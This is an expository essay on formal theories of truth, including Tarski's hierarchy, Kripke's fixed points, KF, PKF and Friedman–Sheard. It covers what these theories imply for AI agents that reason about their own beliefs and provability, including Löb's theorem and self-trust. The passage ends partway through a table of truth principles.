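# What formal theories of truth teach about AI systems that hold beliefs about their own beliefs

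## Truth, belief and self-reference: the background

A formal theory of truth is a set of axioms and rules for the predicate "is true", in a language so precise that a machine could check every inference. Modern work goes back to the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, whose study of truth in formalised languages appeared in 1935. The central difficulty has always been that the most natural axioms for truth lead to a contradiction in a language that can refer to its own sentences, because such a language contains a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". Logicians have responded with many rival theories, each of which gives up something that most people would take for granted about truth.

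Researchers in artificial intelligence met the same difficulty when they wanted agents to reason about themselves. In logic-based AI, an agent stores its beliefs as sentences and draws conclusions from them by formal proof. Designers also want it to reason about what it does not know, what it will believe after more calculation, and whether it should rely on a later version of itself. In a formal language, the phrases "I know", "I believe" and "I can prove" behave much like "is true" and lead to similar contradictions.

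### Why belief has to be a predicate

Suppose an agent is making a plan that depends on calculations it has not done yet. To rely on the results in advance, it needs a belief such as "whatever I come to believe about arithmetic is true". This belief covers all the agent's arithmetical beliefs, including future ones, without stating any of them individually.

There are two ways to put belief into a formal language. An operator attaches to a sentence, as "not" does: from A one forms "I believe that A". A predicate attaches to a name of a sentence, or to a variable that stands for one. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, illustrates the difference with a robot that moves blocks around. Someone adds a striped block while the robot's stored knowledge stays as it was. With an operator the robot can represent that it does not know the striped block to be on the white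 one. It cannot represent the simpler and more useful fact that it knows nothing about a striped block at all, because this means "there is no x such that x is about a striped block and I know x", and an operator does not accept a variable. The belief about arithmetic has the same build:

For every x, if x is a sentence of arithmetic and B(x), then T(x).

Here B stands for "I believe" and T for "is true", and both apply to the variable x. Leitgeb (2007), in *What Theories of Truth Should be Like (but Cannot be)*, gives a parallel case for truth alone. We can suppose that the last sentence Caesar spoke was true without knowing what it was, so "true" must apply to descriptions of sentences as well as to sentences themselves.

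The agent could replace the general statement with a rule that generates its instances ("if I believe that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", and so on). But the instances of a schema are weaker than the generalisation over them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), even the claim that a conjunction is true when both its parts are true does not follow from its separate instances.

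### Coding and the diagonal lemma

If B and T are to apply to sentences, the language needs names for sentences. In 1931, Kurt Gödel used numbers as these names. In a toy version of his method, the digit 1 stands for the symbol "0", 2 for "=" and 3 for "¬" (not). The sentence 0=0 then has the code 121, and its negation ¬0=0 has the code 3121. This turns facts about spelling into facts about numbers. For example, negating a sentence whose code has k digits adds 3 × 10^k to the code. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it has a code too, and a computation can determine whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another.

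Any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can carry out such computations. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. Inside a formula, A in quotation marks stands for the code of A, so T("0=0") is T(121) in the toy scheme.

Coding makes self-reference possible through a result that logicians call the diagonal lemma: for every formula F(x) there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

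D ↔ F("D").

In other words, D is provably equivalent to the statement that D itself has the property F. For example, let F(x) be "x is even". For a formula with code n, let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by putting the number n in place of the formula's variable. This operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can express "d(x) is even". Let b be the code of that formula. Putting b in place of x gives the sentence D, "d(b) is even". By definition, d(b) is the code of the sentence we get by putting b into the formula with code b, which is D. So D holds exactly when the code of D is even, and the theory can prove this by computing d(b).

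This D is not paradoxical, since one can check whether it is true by computing its code and looking at the last digit. But the same construction works for every F that the language can express, and it uses only ordinary arithmetic, so a designer cannot forbid it without forbidding the agent to do arithmetic.

### The liar and Tarski's theorem

The obvious axiom for truth is the T-schema, T("A") ↔ A for every sentence A. Tarski's example was that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. He used the schema as a test, reasoning that a definition that failed to yield such equivalences would get the meaning of "true" wrong. Now let F(x) be "x is not true", and let λ be the sentence that the diagonal lemma supplies for F.

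1. λ ↔ ¬T("λ"), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T("λ") ↔ λ, by the T-schema.
3. T("λ") ↔ ¬T("λ"), from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 is a contradiction, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. As Bolander remarks, an agent that reasons this way becomes useless in the worst case, since it can derive any conclusion, true or false.

Tarski's theorem has two readings. The first is that if a theory of arithmetic is consistent, no formula of its own language satisfies the T-schema, so arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The second is that we can add T to the theory as a new symbol, but the theory becomes inconsistent if we also add the T-schema for every sentence, including sentences that contain T.

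Removing only the instances of the T-schema that cause inconsistency does not give a satisfactory theory of truth, as Vann McGee showed in 1992. Halbach and Rossi (2024) give a short proof in *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*. For any sentence A that the theory cannot refute, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence γ equivalent to "T("γ") if and only if A". The T-sentence for γ is consistent with the theory, but adding it lets us replace T("γ") with γ. This gives γ ↔ (γ ↔ A), which implies A, so the theory now proves A. A consistent set of T-sentences can therefore prove falsehoods of arithmetic. There are also uncountably many maximal consistent sets of T-sentences, so keeping as many instances as possible does not pick out a single theory.

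### The knower

Belief and knowledge differ from truth, so they may not need the full T-schema. One half of the schema, T("A") → A, is Factivity. It is part of what "know" means, since nobody can know a falsehood. The other half, A → T("A"), would be absurd for knowledge because it would make the agent omniscient. A weaker substitute is Necessitation, a rule that lets us infer B("A") only when the agent's theory has proved A.

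The two together are still inconsistent. David Kaplan and Richard Montague found the underlying paradox in 1960. Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* describes it as a purified form of the surprise examination, the puzzle in which a teacher tells pupils that they will have a test on a day they won't foresee. Montague published the version with Necessitation in 1963. Here B means "the agent knows", and κ is a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know κ".

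1. κ ↔ ¬B("κ"), by the diagonal lemma.
2. B("κ") → κ, by Factivity.
3. ¬B("κ"). For if B("κ") held, line 2 would give κ, and line 1 would then give ¬B("κ").
4. κ, from lines 1 and 3.
5. B("κ"), by Necessitation, because line 4 is a proof of κ.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* presents the results of Kaplan and Montague as generalisations of Tarski's theorem, because the T-schema implies both Factivity and Necessitation, but the two together do not imply the T-schema. The contradiction therefore follows from weaker assumptions than the T-schema.

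The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) weakens the assumptions further by doing without unrestricted Necessitation. The agent need only know the theorems of arithmetic, the instances of Factivity, and whatever follows logically from things it knows.

A similar problem arises for belief, even though beliefs can be false and no sensible designer would impose Factivity on them from outside. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that an agent's confidence in its own beliefs is enough to cause trouble, and Halbach and Rossi prove a version of the result. Suppose an agent believes everything its basic theory proves and believes the consequences of its beliefs. Suppose also that whenever it believes A, it believes that it believes A, and that it believes every instance of "if I believe A, then A". The agent can then use lines 1 to 4 as its own reasoning.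 It comes to believe κ, and so believes that it believes κ, but line 3 has already led it to believe that it does not. It therefore ends up believing every sentence. This result doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about the outside world, but on its trust in its own reliability for all sentences without exception.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, Bolander listed three ways out: change the logic, restrict the axioms, or go back to operators, which do not allow sentences like κ. He had restricted the axioms in his thesis, but by 2014 he preferred operators, as did most logicians and AI researchers. Operators often require less computation, and he thought human psychology also supported this choice. Children master beliefs about beliefs at around four and a third layer only at seven or eight, and adults seldom go past the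 third or fourth. So a reasoner that stacks beliefs in explicit layers can apparently do a good deal of social thinking.

That evidence concerns how deeply people nest beliefs, but the agent with the unfinished calculations needs to make a statement about all its beliefs of a certain kind. It is far from clear that a limit on nesting would help it. Not everyone agrees that operators are safe, either. Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that switching from predicates to operators is not enough by itself to escape the paradox. Operators protect an agent from paradox to the extent that they prevent it from generalising about its beliefs.

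### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

With knowledge and belief one can argue about which axioms are right. Provability leaves no such freedom, because arithmetic can define it: "A is provable in S" means that some number codes a proof of A from the axioms of S. Write □A for this, where S is a theory with mechanically checkable axioms that includes PA. Three facts about □, the provability conditions, do all the work:

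- P1: if S proves A, then S proves □A.
- P2: S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: S proves □A → □□A.

P1, Necessitation, holds because S can check any actual proof. P2 holds because one can join two proofs end to end. P3 is P1 proved inside S. The details take about a dozen pages, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

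Since Necessitation holds, the knower paradox shows that a consistent S cannot prove □A → A for every A. In 1955 Martin Löb determined exactly which instances it can prove. Löb's theorem is that if S proves □A → A, then S proves A. To prove this, assume that S proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C with C ↔ (□C → A), so C amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A". Then S proves each of the following.

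1. □C → □(□C → A), from the choice of C, by P1 and P2.
2. □C → (□□C → □A), from line 1 by P2.
3. □C → □A, from line 2, since P3 supplies □□C.
4. □C → A, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. C, because line 4 is what C is equivalent to.
6. □C, from line 5 by P1.
7. A, from lines 4 and 6.

The argument follows Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" to prove that Santa Claus exists. This is a serious problem for the T-schema, because the same reasoning would prove any other claim. If "true" is replaced with "provable", however, the same steps give a valid proof of a theorem.

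Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is older, is the special case of Löb's theorem where A is 0=1. Because S refutes 0=1, the conditional □(0=1) → 0=1 is equivalent to ¬□(0=1), the statement that S is consistent. If S proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem S proves 0=1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

The soundness schema for S is the list of all sentences □A → A, meaning "if A is provable in S, then A." Anyone who relies on S presumably accepts it. Löb's theorem shows that S proves an instance of the schema only when it also proves A. Suppose an agent that reasons in S wants to establish "if I ever prove that this valve is safe to open, then it is safe to open" before it looks for a proof. It can do so only if it can prove outright that the valve is safe. This is the source of what researchers call the Löbian obstacle for agents that act only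 on proof.

One can add the soundness schema for S to S as new axioms. The result, S₁, is a stronger theory, and if every theorem of S is true then so is every theorem of S₁. But S₁ lacks the soundness schema for S₁. Adding that gives S₂, and the series continues into the transfinite, but no theory in it includes its own soundness schema. A theory that did would be inconsistent, by Löb's theorem with 0=1 for A. Gödel applied this point to people in a 1951 lecture. He argued that a person who claims to see with certainty that some system of axioms is correct, and also that it contains all of mathematics, contradicts himself, because he also sees that the system is consistent, which the system cannot prove.

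### Consistent theories that are wrong about numbers

A theory can also go badly wrong without contradicting itself. Gödel's theorem gives the standard example.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true, and every consistent theory in ordinary first-order logic has one. The standard model of arithmetic consists of 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the usual addition and multiplication. A theory of arithmetic is sound if everything it proves is true in the standard model. PA also has non-standard models, which contain the ordinary numbers and extra elements larger than all of them, so counting up from 0 never reaches the extra elements.

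We can add to PA the axiom "PA is inconsistent", that is, "some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA". If PA is consistent, so is the enlarged theory. Otherwise PA would refute the new axiom and thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Yet the new axiom is false. The enlarged theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0=1, but it also proves, by computation, that 0 does not code such a proof, that 1 does not, and so on for every ordinary number. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent (ω is the sequence of natural numbers).

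No contradiction follows because a proof has finitely many lines and can use only finitely many of the statements about 0, 1, 2 and so on, which always leave room for an exception further on. In a model of the theory, the exception is one of the extra, non-standard elements, so the theory cannot be true of the standard numbers. An agent that reasoned from these axioms would expect a search through all the proofs of PA to find a contradiction eventually. The search would never end, and nothing the agent saw along the way would refute its expectation.

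ω-inconsistency does not always bring false arithmetic with it. Add to PA a new name c and the axioms c≠0, c≠1, c≠2 and so on. The theory proves of each number in turn that it is not c, and also proves that something is c, so it is ω-inconsistent. But every theorem that does not mention c is an ordinary theorem of PA. Only the new vocabulary has gone wrong, since c cannot name any actual number.

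This second example is the better guide to truth theories, because the new vocabulary in them is T. A theory may be entirely reliable about plain arithmetic and still leave T without its intended interpretation. Leitgeb explains that truth applies to sentences, which are finite strings of signs, so a theory that excludes the standard interpretation is no longer about the objects it was meant to describe. Halbach and Rossi conclude that a consistency proof alone does not show that a proposed solution removes a paradox, because the solution may still exclude the standard model or make the predicate trivial by applying it to everything or to nothing.

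### What "reflection" means

Writers on truth, proof and probability use the word "reflection" for different demands. Some of these demands are harmless in settings where others are inconsistent, so it helps to distinguish them.

- *Naive reflection* is the demand that what a system holds about its own truths or beliefs match them exactly, for every sentence. For truth, this is the T-schema.
- The *soundness schema* for a theory S consists of all sentences "if A is provable in S, then A". Logicians call it a reflection principle for S. In a language with a truth predicate, a single sentence can replace the list: "everything provable in S is true", the Global Reflection Principle.
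- *Outer* and *inner reflection* concern agents that believe things to a degree. Such an agent has actual probabilities, P, and its language may also contain a symbol for them, Pr. Outer reflection holds if the agent's beliefs about its probabilities are in fact right up to any margin. If P(A) is 0.65, for example, the agent is certain that Pr("A") lies between 0.64 and 0.66, though perhaps not that it is exactly 0.65. Inner reflection holds if the agent also believes this general principle about itself.
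- *Van Fraassen's principle*, after the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is a rule of deference: given that my present or later probability for A is a, my probability for A should be a.

The soundness schema goes only from provability to fact, and a theory can contain it for a weaker theory without difficulty. Naive reflection goes in both directions and allows no exceptions. Outer reflection concerns how accurately an agent describes its own state, and an agent could satisfy it while being wrong about nearly everything else. Van Fraassen's principle links an agent's opinion about A to its opinion about its own probability for A. Of these principles, it is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by trusting their later judgement.

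### Four desiderata

Leitgeb lists eight things that a theory of truth should do "at least at first glance", and shows that no theory does them all. Three of the eight, along with consistency, which he assumes throughout, also apply to beliefs.

| Property | For a truth predicate | For an agent's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The theory proves no contradiction | No sentence and its negation both have probability 1 |
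| ω-consistency | The theory does not prove that some number has a property while proving of each in turn that it lacks it | Countable additivity: the probability that some number has a property is the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n has it |
| Compositionality | "Not A" is true exactly when A is not, and similarly for "and", "or" and "every" | The probability of "not A" is 1 minus that of A |
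| Naive reflection | Every instance of the T-schema holds | Pr("A") matches P(A) exactly, for every A |

Leitgeb's own requirement is slightly stronger than ω-consistency. He says the theory should permit the standard interpretation of its terms, which no ω-inconsistent theory does. The entry for compositional probability is limited because, even without paradox, the probabilities of A and B do not determine the probability of "A and B". If A and B each have probability one half, "A and B" may have any probability from 0 to one half.

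Two more of Leitgeb's norms matter here, because a theory can violate them and still appear to satisfy the short list. They are that the truth predicate should apply without restriction, even to sentences that contain it, and that the logic should be classical. Tarski's theorem shows that a theory that meets both norms cannot be consistent and also satisfy naive reflection. Giving up naive reflection is still not enough to secure the rest, because McGee proved in 1985 that a truth predicate that is compositional and classical throughout has no standard interpretation.

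Leitgeb finds theories that satisfy several of the largest combinations of norms not yet ruled out. One gives up the standard interpretation, another gives up compositionality, and another keeps every T-sentence but gives up classical logic. He leaves open whether some of the norms should take priority over the others.

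## Tarski's hierarchy and Kripke's fixed points: sound theories with restricted reflection

Tarski responded to the liar paradox by replacing the single truth predicate with a series of languages, each containing a truth predicate for the language below it. Saul Kripke, in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), kept a single predicate but let some sentences lack a truth value. Both approaches have standard models, so an agent that used either could rely on its arithmetic. But with either approach, the agent cannot say or prove some things about the truth of its own statements.

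### Truth by levels

Let L₀ be the language of arithmetic, without any truth predicate. L₁ adds a predicate T₁ for the sentences of L₀, L₂ adds a predicate T₂ for the sentences of L₁, and so on. The axioms for T₁ are the clauses of Tarski's definition of truth. For all sentences A and B of L₀:

- An equation is true if and only if its two sides have the same value.
- "Not A" is true if and only if A is not.
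- "A and B" is true if and only if both A and B are, and "A or B" if and only if at least one is.
- "For every x, A(x)" is true if and only if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on all are, and "for some x, A(x)" if and only if at least one is.

On their own, these axioms add no new theorems of arithmetic to PA. They also have strange non-standard models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one where "0≠0 or 0≠0 or ..." counts as true if the number of disjuncts is non-standard. Allowing proofs by induction about T₁ excludes such cases. The level 1 theory can then prove that the axioms of PA are true and that its rules of inference preserve truth. By induction on the length of proofs, it follows that everything provable in PA is true. This is the Global Reflection Principle for PA, which cannot be proved at level 0. It implies that PA is consistent, since 0=1 is not true.

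The liar sentence produces no contradiction here. Let λ₁ be a sentence equivalent to "λ₁ is not true₁", where "true₁" expresses T₁. Because λ₁ contains T₁, it belongs to L₁, and the axioms for T₁ do not cover it. If we stipulate that T₁ applies only to sentences of L₀, then λ₁ is not true₁. Since λ₁ is equivalent to this claim, it holds, and at the next level we can add that it is true₂. But a speaker of L₁ cannot say in L₁ that everything they assert in it is true.

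An agent built this way would sort its beliefs into levels, with beliefs about numbers and blocks at level 0, beliefs about the truth of its level-0 beliefs at level 1, and so on. This is enough for the agent with the unfinished calculations, which can believe at level 1 that whatever it comes to believe about arithmetic is true₁. But it cannot believe that all its beliefs are true, because a belief about the truth of other beliefs always belongs to a higher level than the beliefs it covers.

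An agent may also not know which level it needs. Kripke illustrates this with the Watergate scandal. Suppose John Dean, the White House counsel, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false. Dean's "false" needs a higher level than any in Nixon's statements, but Dean does not know what those levels are. Now suppose Nixon asserts the same of everything Dean says about Watergate. Each man means to include the other's statement, and with fixed levels at most one can succeed. Yet we can often tell who is right. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, then Nixon's claim is false, and if everything else Nixon said is false too, then Dean's claim is true. Two agents that assess each other's reports would be in the same position, as would an agent that has to judge a successor without knowing how many layers of belief the successor will have.

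Removing the bottom of the hierarchy does not help. In 1989 Albert Visser studied an endless series of truth predicates, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each applies to sentences about the later ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the resulting theory has no standard model. This should worry anyone who wants an endless line of agents in which each relies on the later ones.

### Building the least fixed point

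Kripke starts with a person who is learning the word "true". We tell them to call a sentence true exactly when they would assert the sentence itself. At first the rule helps only with sentences like "snow is white". Once the learner has called that sentence true, they can assert "'snow is white' is true" and then call this second sentence true as well.

Kripke gives the predicate T two sets of sentences, those it is true of and those it is false of, and a sentence may belong to neither. The logician Stephen Kleene's "strong" rules then determine whether a complex sentence is true, false or neither.

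- "Not A" is true if A is false, false if A is true, and otherwise undefined.
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other is undefined. It is false if both are false, and otherwise undefined.
- "A and B" is false if at least one part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise undefined.
- "For every x, A(x)" is true if all its instances are true, false if at least one is false, and otherwise undefined.

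At stage 0 both sets are empty, so T is undefined for every sentence. The rules still make every sentence of plain arithmetic true or false. For stage 1, we put the sentences that were true at stage 0 into the first set and the false ones into the second, then apply the rules again. We repeat this step for every finite stage. At stage ω, which follows all the finite stages, we combine the sets from those stages and then continue as before.

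Once a sentence is true or false, later stages never reverse its value, because under Kleene's rules, deciding an undefined sentence can fill further gaps but cannot change values already assigned. Since the stock of sentences is fixed, the process must reach a stage where nothing changes, which is the least fixed point.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Least fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
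| 1+1=2 | true | true | true | true |
| T("1+1=2") | undefined | true | true | true |
| The liar λ, which amounts to ¬T("λ") | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| The truth-teller τ, which amounts to T("τ") | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The liar sentence λ gets a value only after T("λ") has one, and T("λ") gets a value only if λ had one at an earlier stage. So λ gets no value at any stage. The same reasoning applies to the truth-teller, "this sentence is true".

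The two sentences differ if we start from different sets. Suppose we put τ in the first set at stage 0. Then T("τ") is true, so τ is true and stays in the set at every later stage. This leads to another fixed point, where τ is true, and we can similarly construct one where τ is false. The liar has no value in any fixed point, because λ would be false if it were true and true if it were false. Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it has a value in the least fixed point and *paradoxical* if it has no value in any.

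Kripke's construction doesn't need level labels on sentences. If Dean's one true remark gets its value at stage 5, then Nixon's sweeping claim is false by stage 6, and Dean's own sweeping claim can become true after that. If the facts were different, the same sentences might be undefined. Kripke counts this in the theory's favour, because whether an ordinary statement about truth is paradoxical can depend on what other people have said.

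At a fixed point, A and T("A") always have the same status. The language also contains all the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy. For instance, "true₁" is "true, and free of the word 'true'". But the construction does not make the liar sentence λ true, and we cannot say so in the language itself, because "λ is not true" is as undefined as λ. We need a richer language in which to describe the construction. Kripke concedes that in this respect the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

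### The Kripke–Feferman theory

An agent needs axioms to reason with as well as a model. In lectures from 1979 onwards, the logician Solomon Feferman set out a theory now known as KF, which describes Kripke's fixed points in classical logic. Its axioms treat truth and falsity separately, and "A is false" means that "not A" is true. KF contains PA, with induction for formulas that contain T, and the following axioms for all sentences A and B, including those that contain T:

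- An equation is true if and only if its sides have the same value, and its negation is true if and only if they differ.
- T("not not A") ↔ T("A").
- T("A and B") holds if and only if T("A") and T("B") do. T("not (A and B)") holds if and only if T("not A") or T("not B") does. The axioms for "or" mirror these.
- T("for every x, A(x)") holds if and only if T holds of every instance. The negation is true if and only if the negation of some instance is. The axioms for "some" mirror these.
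- T("A is true") ↔ T("A"), and T("A is not true") ↔ T("not A").
- Consistency: T("A") and T("not A") never both hold.

Some versions omit the last axiom. All of them omit the principle that "not A" is true exactly when A is not true, because it would contradict the axiom T("A is true") ↔ T("A"). The Friedman–Sheard theory includes the principle and omits that axiom, but it is ω-inconsistent.

KF has standard models. We get one from the ordinary numbers and any of Kripke's fixed points by letting T apply to exactly the sentences true at that fixed point. This "closes off" the gaps, so T is false of the liar. One can check that each axiom holds. For example, "A is not true" is true at the fixed point exactly when A is false there, which is what the corresponding axiom requires. KF is therefore ω-consistent, and everything it proves about plain arithmetic is true.

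However, KF also proves the liar sentence λ. With a suitable coding, λ is literally the sentence ¬T("λ"). Halbach and Horsten (2006) give a short proof in *Axiomatizing Kripke's Theory of Truth*.

1. Suppose T("λ"). Since λ is the sentence "λ is not true", this sentence is true.
2. T("not λ"), from line 1 by the axiom for "A is not true".
3. ¬T("λ"), because lines 1 and 2 together would violate Consistency.
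4. λ, because line 3 is λ.

So KF proves λ and also proves that λ is not true. Applying Necessitation to line 4 would give T("λ"), which contradicts line 3, so KF cannot have that rule. The knower paradox also rules out Necessitation, since KF with Consistency proves Factivity, T("A") → A, for every sentence A.

Dropping Consistency does not restore the match between proof and truth. Halbach and Horsten show that even without it, KF becomes inconsistent if we add both Necessitation and its converse, which lets us infer A from a proof of T("A"). Classical logic gives "λ or T("λ")" and "not λ or not T("λ")". Applying Necessitation to both and simplifying, we get T("λ") and T("not λ"). Hence T("λ and not λ"), and the converse rule lets us infer the contradiction "λ and not λ".

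### Asserting what one denies is true

An agent that took KF as its theory of truth would assert the liar sentence λ and also assert that λ is not true. It would do the same with "λ or not λ", which it accepts as a matter of logic. This is like saying "it is raining, but it is not true that it is raining". The agent's statements are consistent, since they all hold in the closed-off models, but its word "true" does not apply to everything it is prepared to assert.

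*In defence of PKF* (Rumfitt 2023) reviews the dispute over whether this matters. Vann McGee considers it a decisive objection, because a proof should give us reason to think its conclusion true. Tim Maudlin replies that asserting a sentence is different from calling it true, and that it can be permissible to assert an ungrounded sentence. Rumfitt is not persuaded, because many philosophers since Frege have understood asserting something as presenting it as true, and Maudlin would need to supply another account of assertion.

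The mismatch matters for self-trust because it leads KF to refute the sentence "everything provable in KF is true", whereas most theories merely fail to prove such a sentence about themselves. KF proves λ, so it also proves that λ is provable in KF, yet it proves that λ is not true. One can still add the soundness schema for KF, "if A is provable in KF, then A", to KF without contradiction, because every instance holds in the closed-off models. A successor could consistently accept KF's theorems one at a time, but it could not endorse them all by calling them true in KF's sense.

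Logicians distinguish KF's *external logic*, the classical logic used in its proofs, from its *internal logic*, which governs the sentences it proves to be true. William Reinhardt proposed accepting only the sentences KF proves true, since they hold in all of Kripke's fixed points, and treating the rest of KF as a tool for finding them. He asked whether the tool could always be avoided, with every such sentence having a KF proof in which each line is also provably true.

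Halbach and Horsten show that KF proves some sentences true only by using axioms that it does not prove true. One such sentence is the consistency statement for PA. Most of KF's axioms about truth generalise over all sentences, including the liar, so they have no truth value in the fixed points and KF does not prove them true. A proof of PA's consistency that avoided these axioms could be turned into a proof in PA, and PA does not prove its own consistency.

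### Changing the logic instead

Halbach and Horsten concluded that the agent should reason in the logic of Kripke's construction. Their theory, PKF ("partial KF"), replaces KF's axioms with rules of inference that hold even when some sentences are undefined. From "A is not true" one may infer that "not A" is true, and vice versa. PKF proves A exactly when it proves T("A"), so its internal and external logic coincide. PKF does not prove the liar sentence λ. One can infer "not λ" from λ and λ from "not λ", but in this logic those inferences show that λ is undefined and do not produce a contradiction.

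Reasoning in PKF is harder, however. In classical logic, if we can derive B from the assumption A, we may conclude "if A, then B". PKF does not allow this in general, because "if A, then A" is undefined when A is undefined. "A or not A" is then undefined too. Feferman complained that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning" was possible in such a logic. Sentences of plain arithmetic still behave classically, so the restriction affects only sentences with the word "true".

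Even so, PKF proves less arithmetic than KF. Logicians measure the strength of such theories by how many levels of Tarski's hierarchy one can reconstruct in them. The levels continue past the finite ones to ω, then to ω², ω³ and eventually ω^ω, and much further on to ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. KF recovers all the levels below ε₀, but PKF recovers only those below ω^ω. Reaching the higher levels depends on induction along these longer orderings, and the usual proof of that induction is not available in PKF. PKF is still stronger by this measure than the Friedman–Sheard theory, which recovers only the finite levels.

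Halbach later came to think that PKF gives up too much. Rumfitt defends the theory as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "true". In P. F. Strawson's formulation, a statement is true if things are as it says they are. If the liar sentence says nothing, then neither "things are as it says" nor "things are not as it says" has any content, so it is appropriate to leave its truth value undefined. Rumfitt accepts that there is also an external sense of "true", in which the liar is not true because it says nothing. We acquire this sense by reflecting on the whole construction from outside, and he doubts that KF captures it. This is a reasonable defence of PKF as an analysis of the word "true", but it is less helpful to a designer, because an agent that reasons about its own reliability will have reason to use the external sense.

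### How much stays undefined

A more general complaint appears in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wanted a theory of truth for AI that reasons about itself, and they call Kripke's type of solution "somewhat unsatisfying". They object that the language has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and that there is no bound on the number of undefined sentences. They add that when the subject is self-reference, many properties of interest become undefined, not only contrived examples like the liar. They prefer to give sentences intermediate probabilities.

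Kripke's defenders can answer some of these objections. In KF one can say that neither A nor "not A" is true, and KF proves this of the liar, although this ability comes with the mismatch between proof and truth. An agent that moves from Tarski's finite levels to Kripke's language can still express everything it could before. Kripke also considers an alternative to Kleene's rules, *supervaluations*, which count a sentence as true if it is true under every admissible way of filling the gaps. "λ or not λ" is then true, and with suitable restrictions so is the general claim that no sentence is true together with its negation. But truth is then no longer compositional, because "λ or not λ" is true although neither of its parts is.

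Applying the construction to belief takes more work. Kripke suggested starting with an operator, "the agent believes that", and defining the predicate "A is believed" as "it is true that the agent believes that A". He had philosophical doubts about the treatment of belief this requires. Others have since adapted his method to probability.

The objection is strongest for the statements an agent would use to express trust in itself. The restricted statement "whatever I come to believe about arithmetic is true" is grounded. It gets its value at stage 1, once T is defined for every arithmetical sentence, so it is enough for the agent with the unfinished calculations. Now let G be the unrestricted version, "everything I believe is true", and suppose that the agent believes G and that all its other beliefs are true and grounded. Then G holds if and only if G is true, which makes it a truth-teller.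 It is undefined in the least fixed point, true in some other fixed points and false in others. If the agent has even one false grounded belief, G is grounded and false. The construction can therefore establish that an agent's general trust in itself is mistaken, but it can make that trust true only if we start with G already in the extension of T.

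## The Friedman–Sheard theory: compositional truth that is ω-inconsistent

KF proves the liar sentence and also proves that it is not true. In 1987 Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard described a theory, FS, without this mismatch. *A System of Complete and Consistent Truth* (Halbach 1994) gave FS the form that logicians now use. FS has classical logic, and it proves a sentence exactly when it proves that the sentence is true. Tarski's clauses for "not", "and", "or", "every" and "some" hold for all sentences, including those that contain the word "true". But FS is ω-inconsistent, so no interpretation of "true" makes all its theorems true of the standard numbers.

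### Axioms and rules

FS contains PA, with induction for formulas that contain T. Its axioms for truth are the clauses from level 1 of Tarski's hierarchy, without the restriction to sentences of plain arithmetic. Two of them do most of the work in what follows:

- T("not A") holds if and only if T("A") does not.
- T("for every x, A(x)") holds if and only if T holds of every instance, and T("for some x, A(x)") if and only if T holds of at least one.

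FS also has two rules: Necessitation, which leads from a proof of A to T("A"), and its converse.

FS has no axiom for sentences of the form "A is true". It can't add KF's axiom T("A is true") ↔ T("A"), because that contradicts its axiom for "not". Since λ is the sentence "λ is not true", T("λ") is the same as T("λ is not true"), which is equivalent to ¬T("λ is true") by the axiom for "not", and then to ¬T("λ") by KF's axiom. Instead, the rules of FS let us infer from a proof of 1+1=2 that "1+1=2" is true, then that "'1+1=2' is true" is true, and so on.

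Neither rule can become an axiom. Suppose we add Factivity, T("A") → A. Applied to "not A", Factivity gives T("not A") → not A. By the axiom for "not", this means that if A is not true, then not A, or equivalently A → T("A"). So Factivity implies the other half of the T-schema, and the liar paradox follows.

FS proves "λ or not λ" and therefore proves that one of the two is true. It does not prove which, because proving either would lead to a contradiction. If FS proved λ, Necessitation would give T("λ"), which is equivalent to "not λ". If it proved "not λ", it would also prove T("λ"), and the converse rule would give λ. An agent that reasoned in FS would thus never have to both assert a sentence and deny its truth.

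### Which principles can be combined

FS came out of Friedman and Sheard's systematic study of which combinations of twelve principles about truth are consistent. Their base theory includes PA and assumes that T applies to every logically valid sentence and to the basic axioms of arithmetic, and that B is true whenever A and "if A, then B" are true. There are exactly nine maximal combinations, meaning consistent sets that become inconsistent if any of the remaining principles is added. *The Friedman-Sheard programme in intuitionistic logic* (Leigh and Rathjen, 2012) lists these sets, which are numbered 1 to 9 here. FS corresponds to set 4.

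| Principle | Sets that contain it |
|---|---|
| If A, then A is true | 1 |
| If A is true, then A (Factivity) | 8 |
| If A is true, then "A is true" is true | 1, 2, 7, 8, 9 |
| If "A is true" is true, then A is true | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| A and "not A" are never both true | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 |
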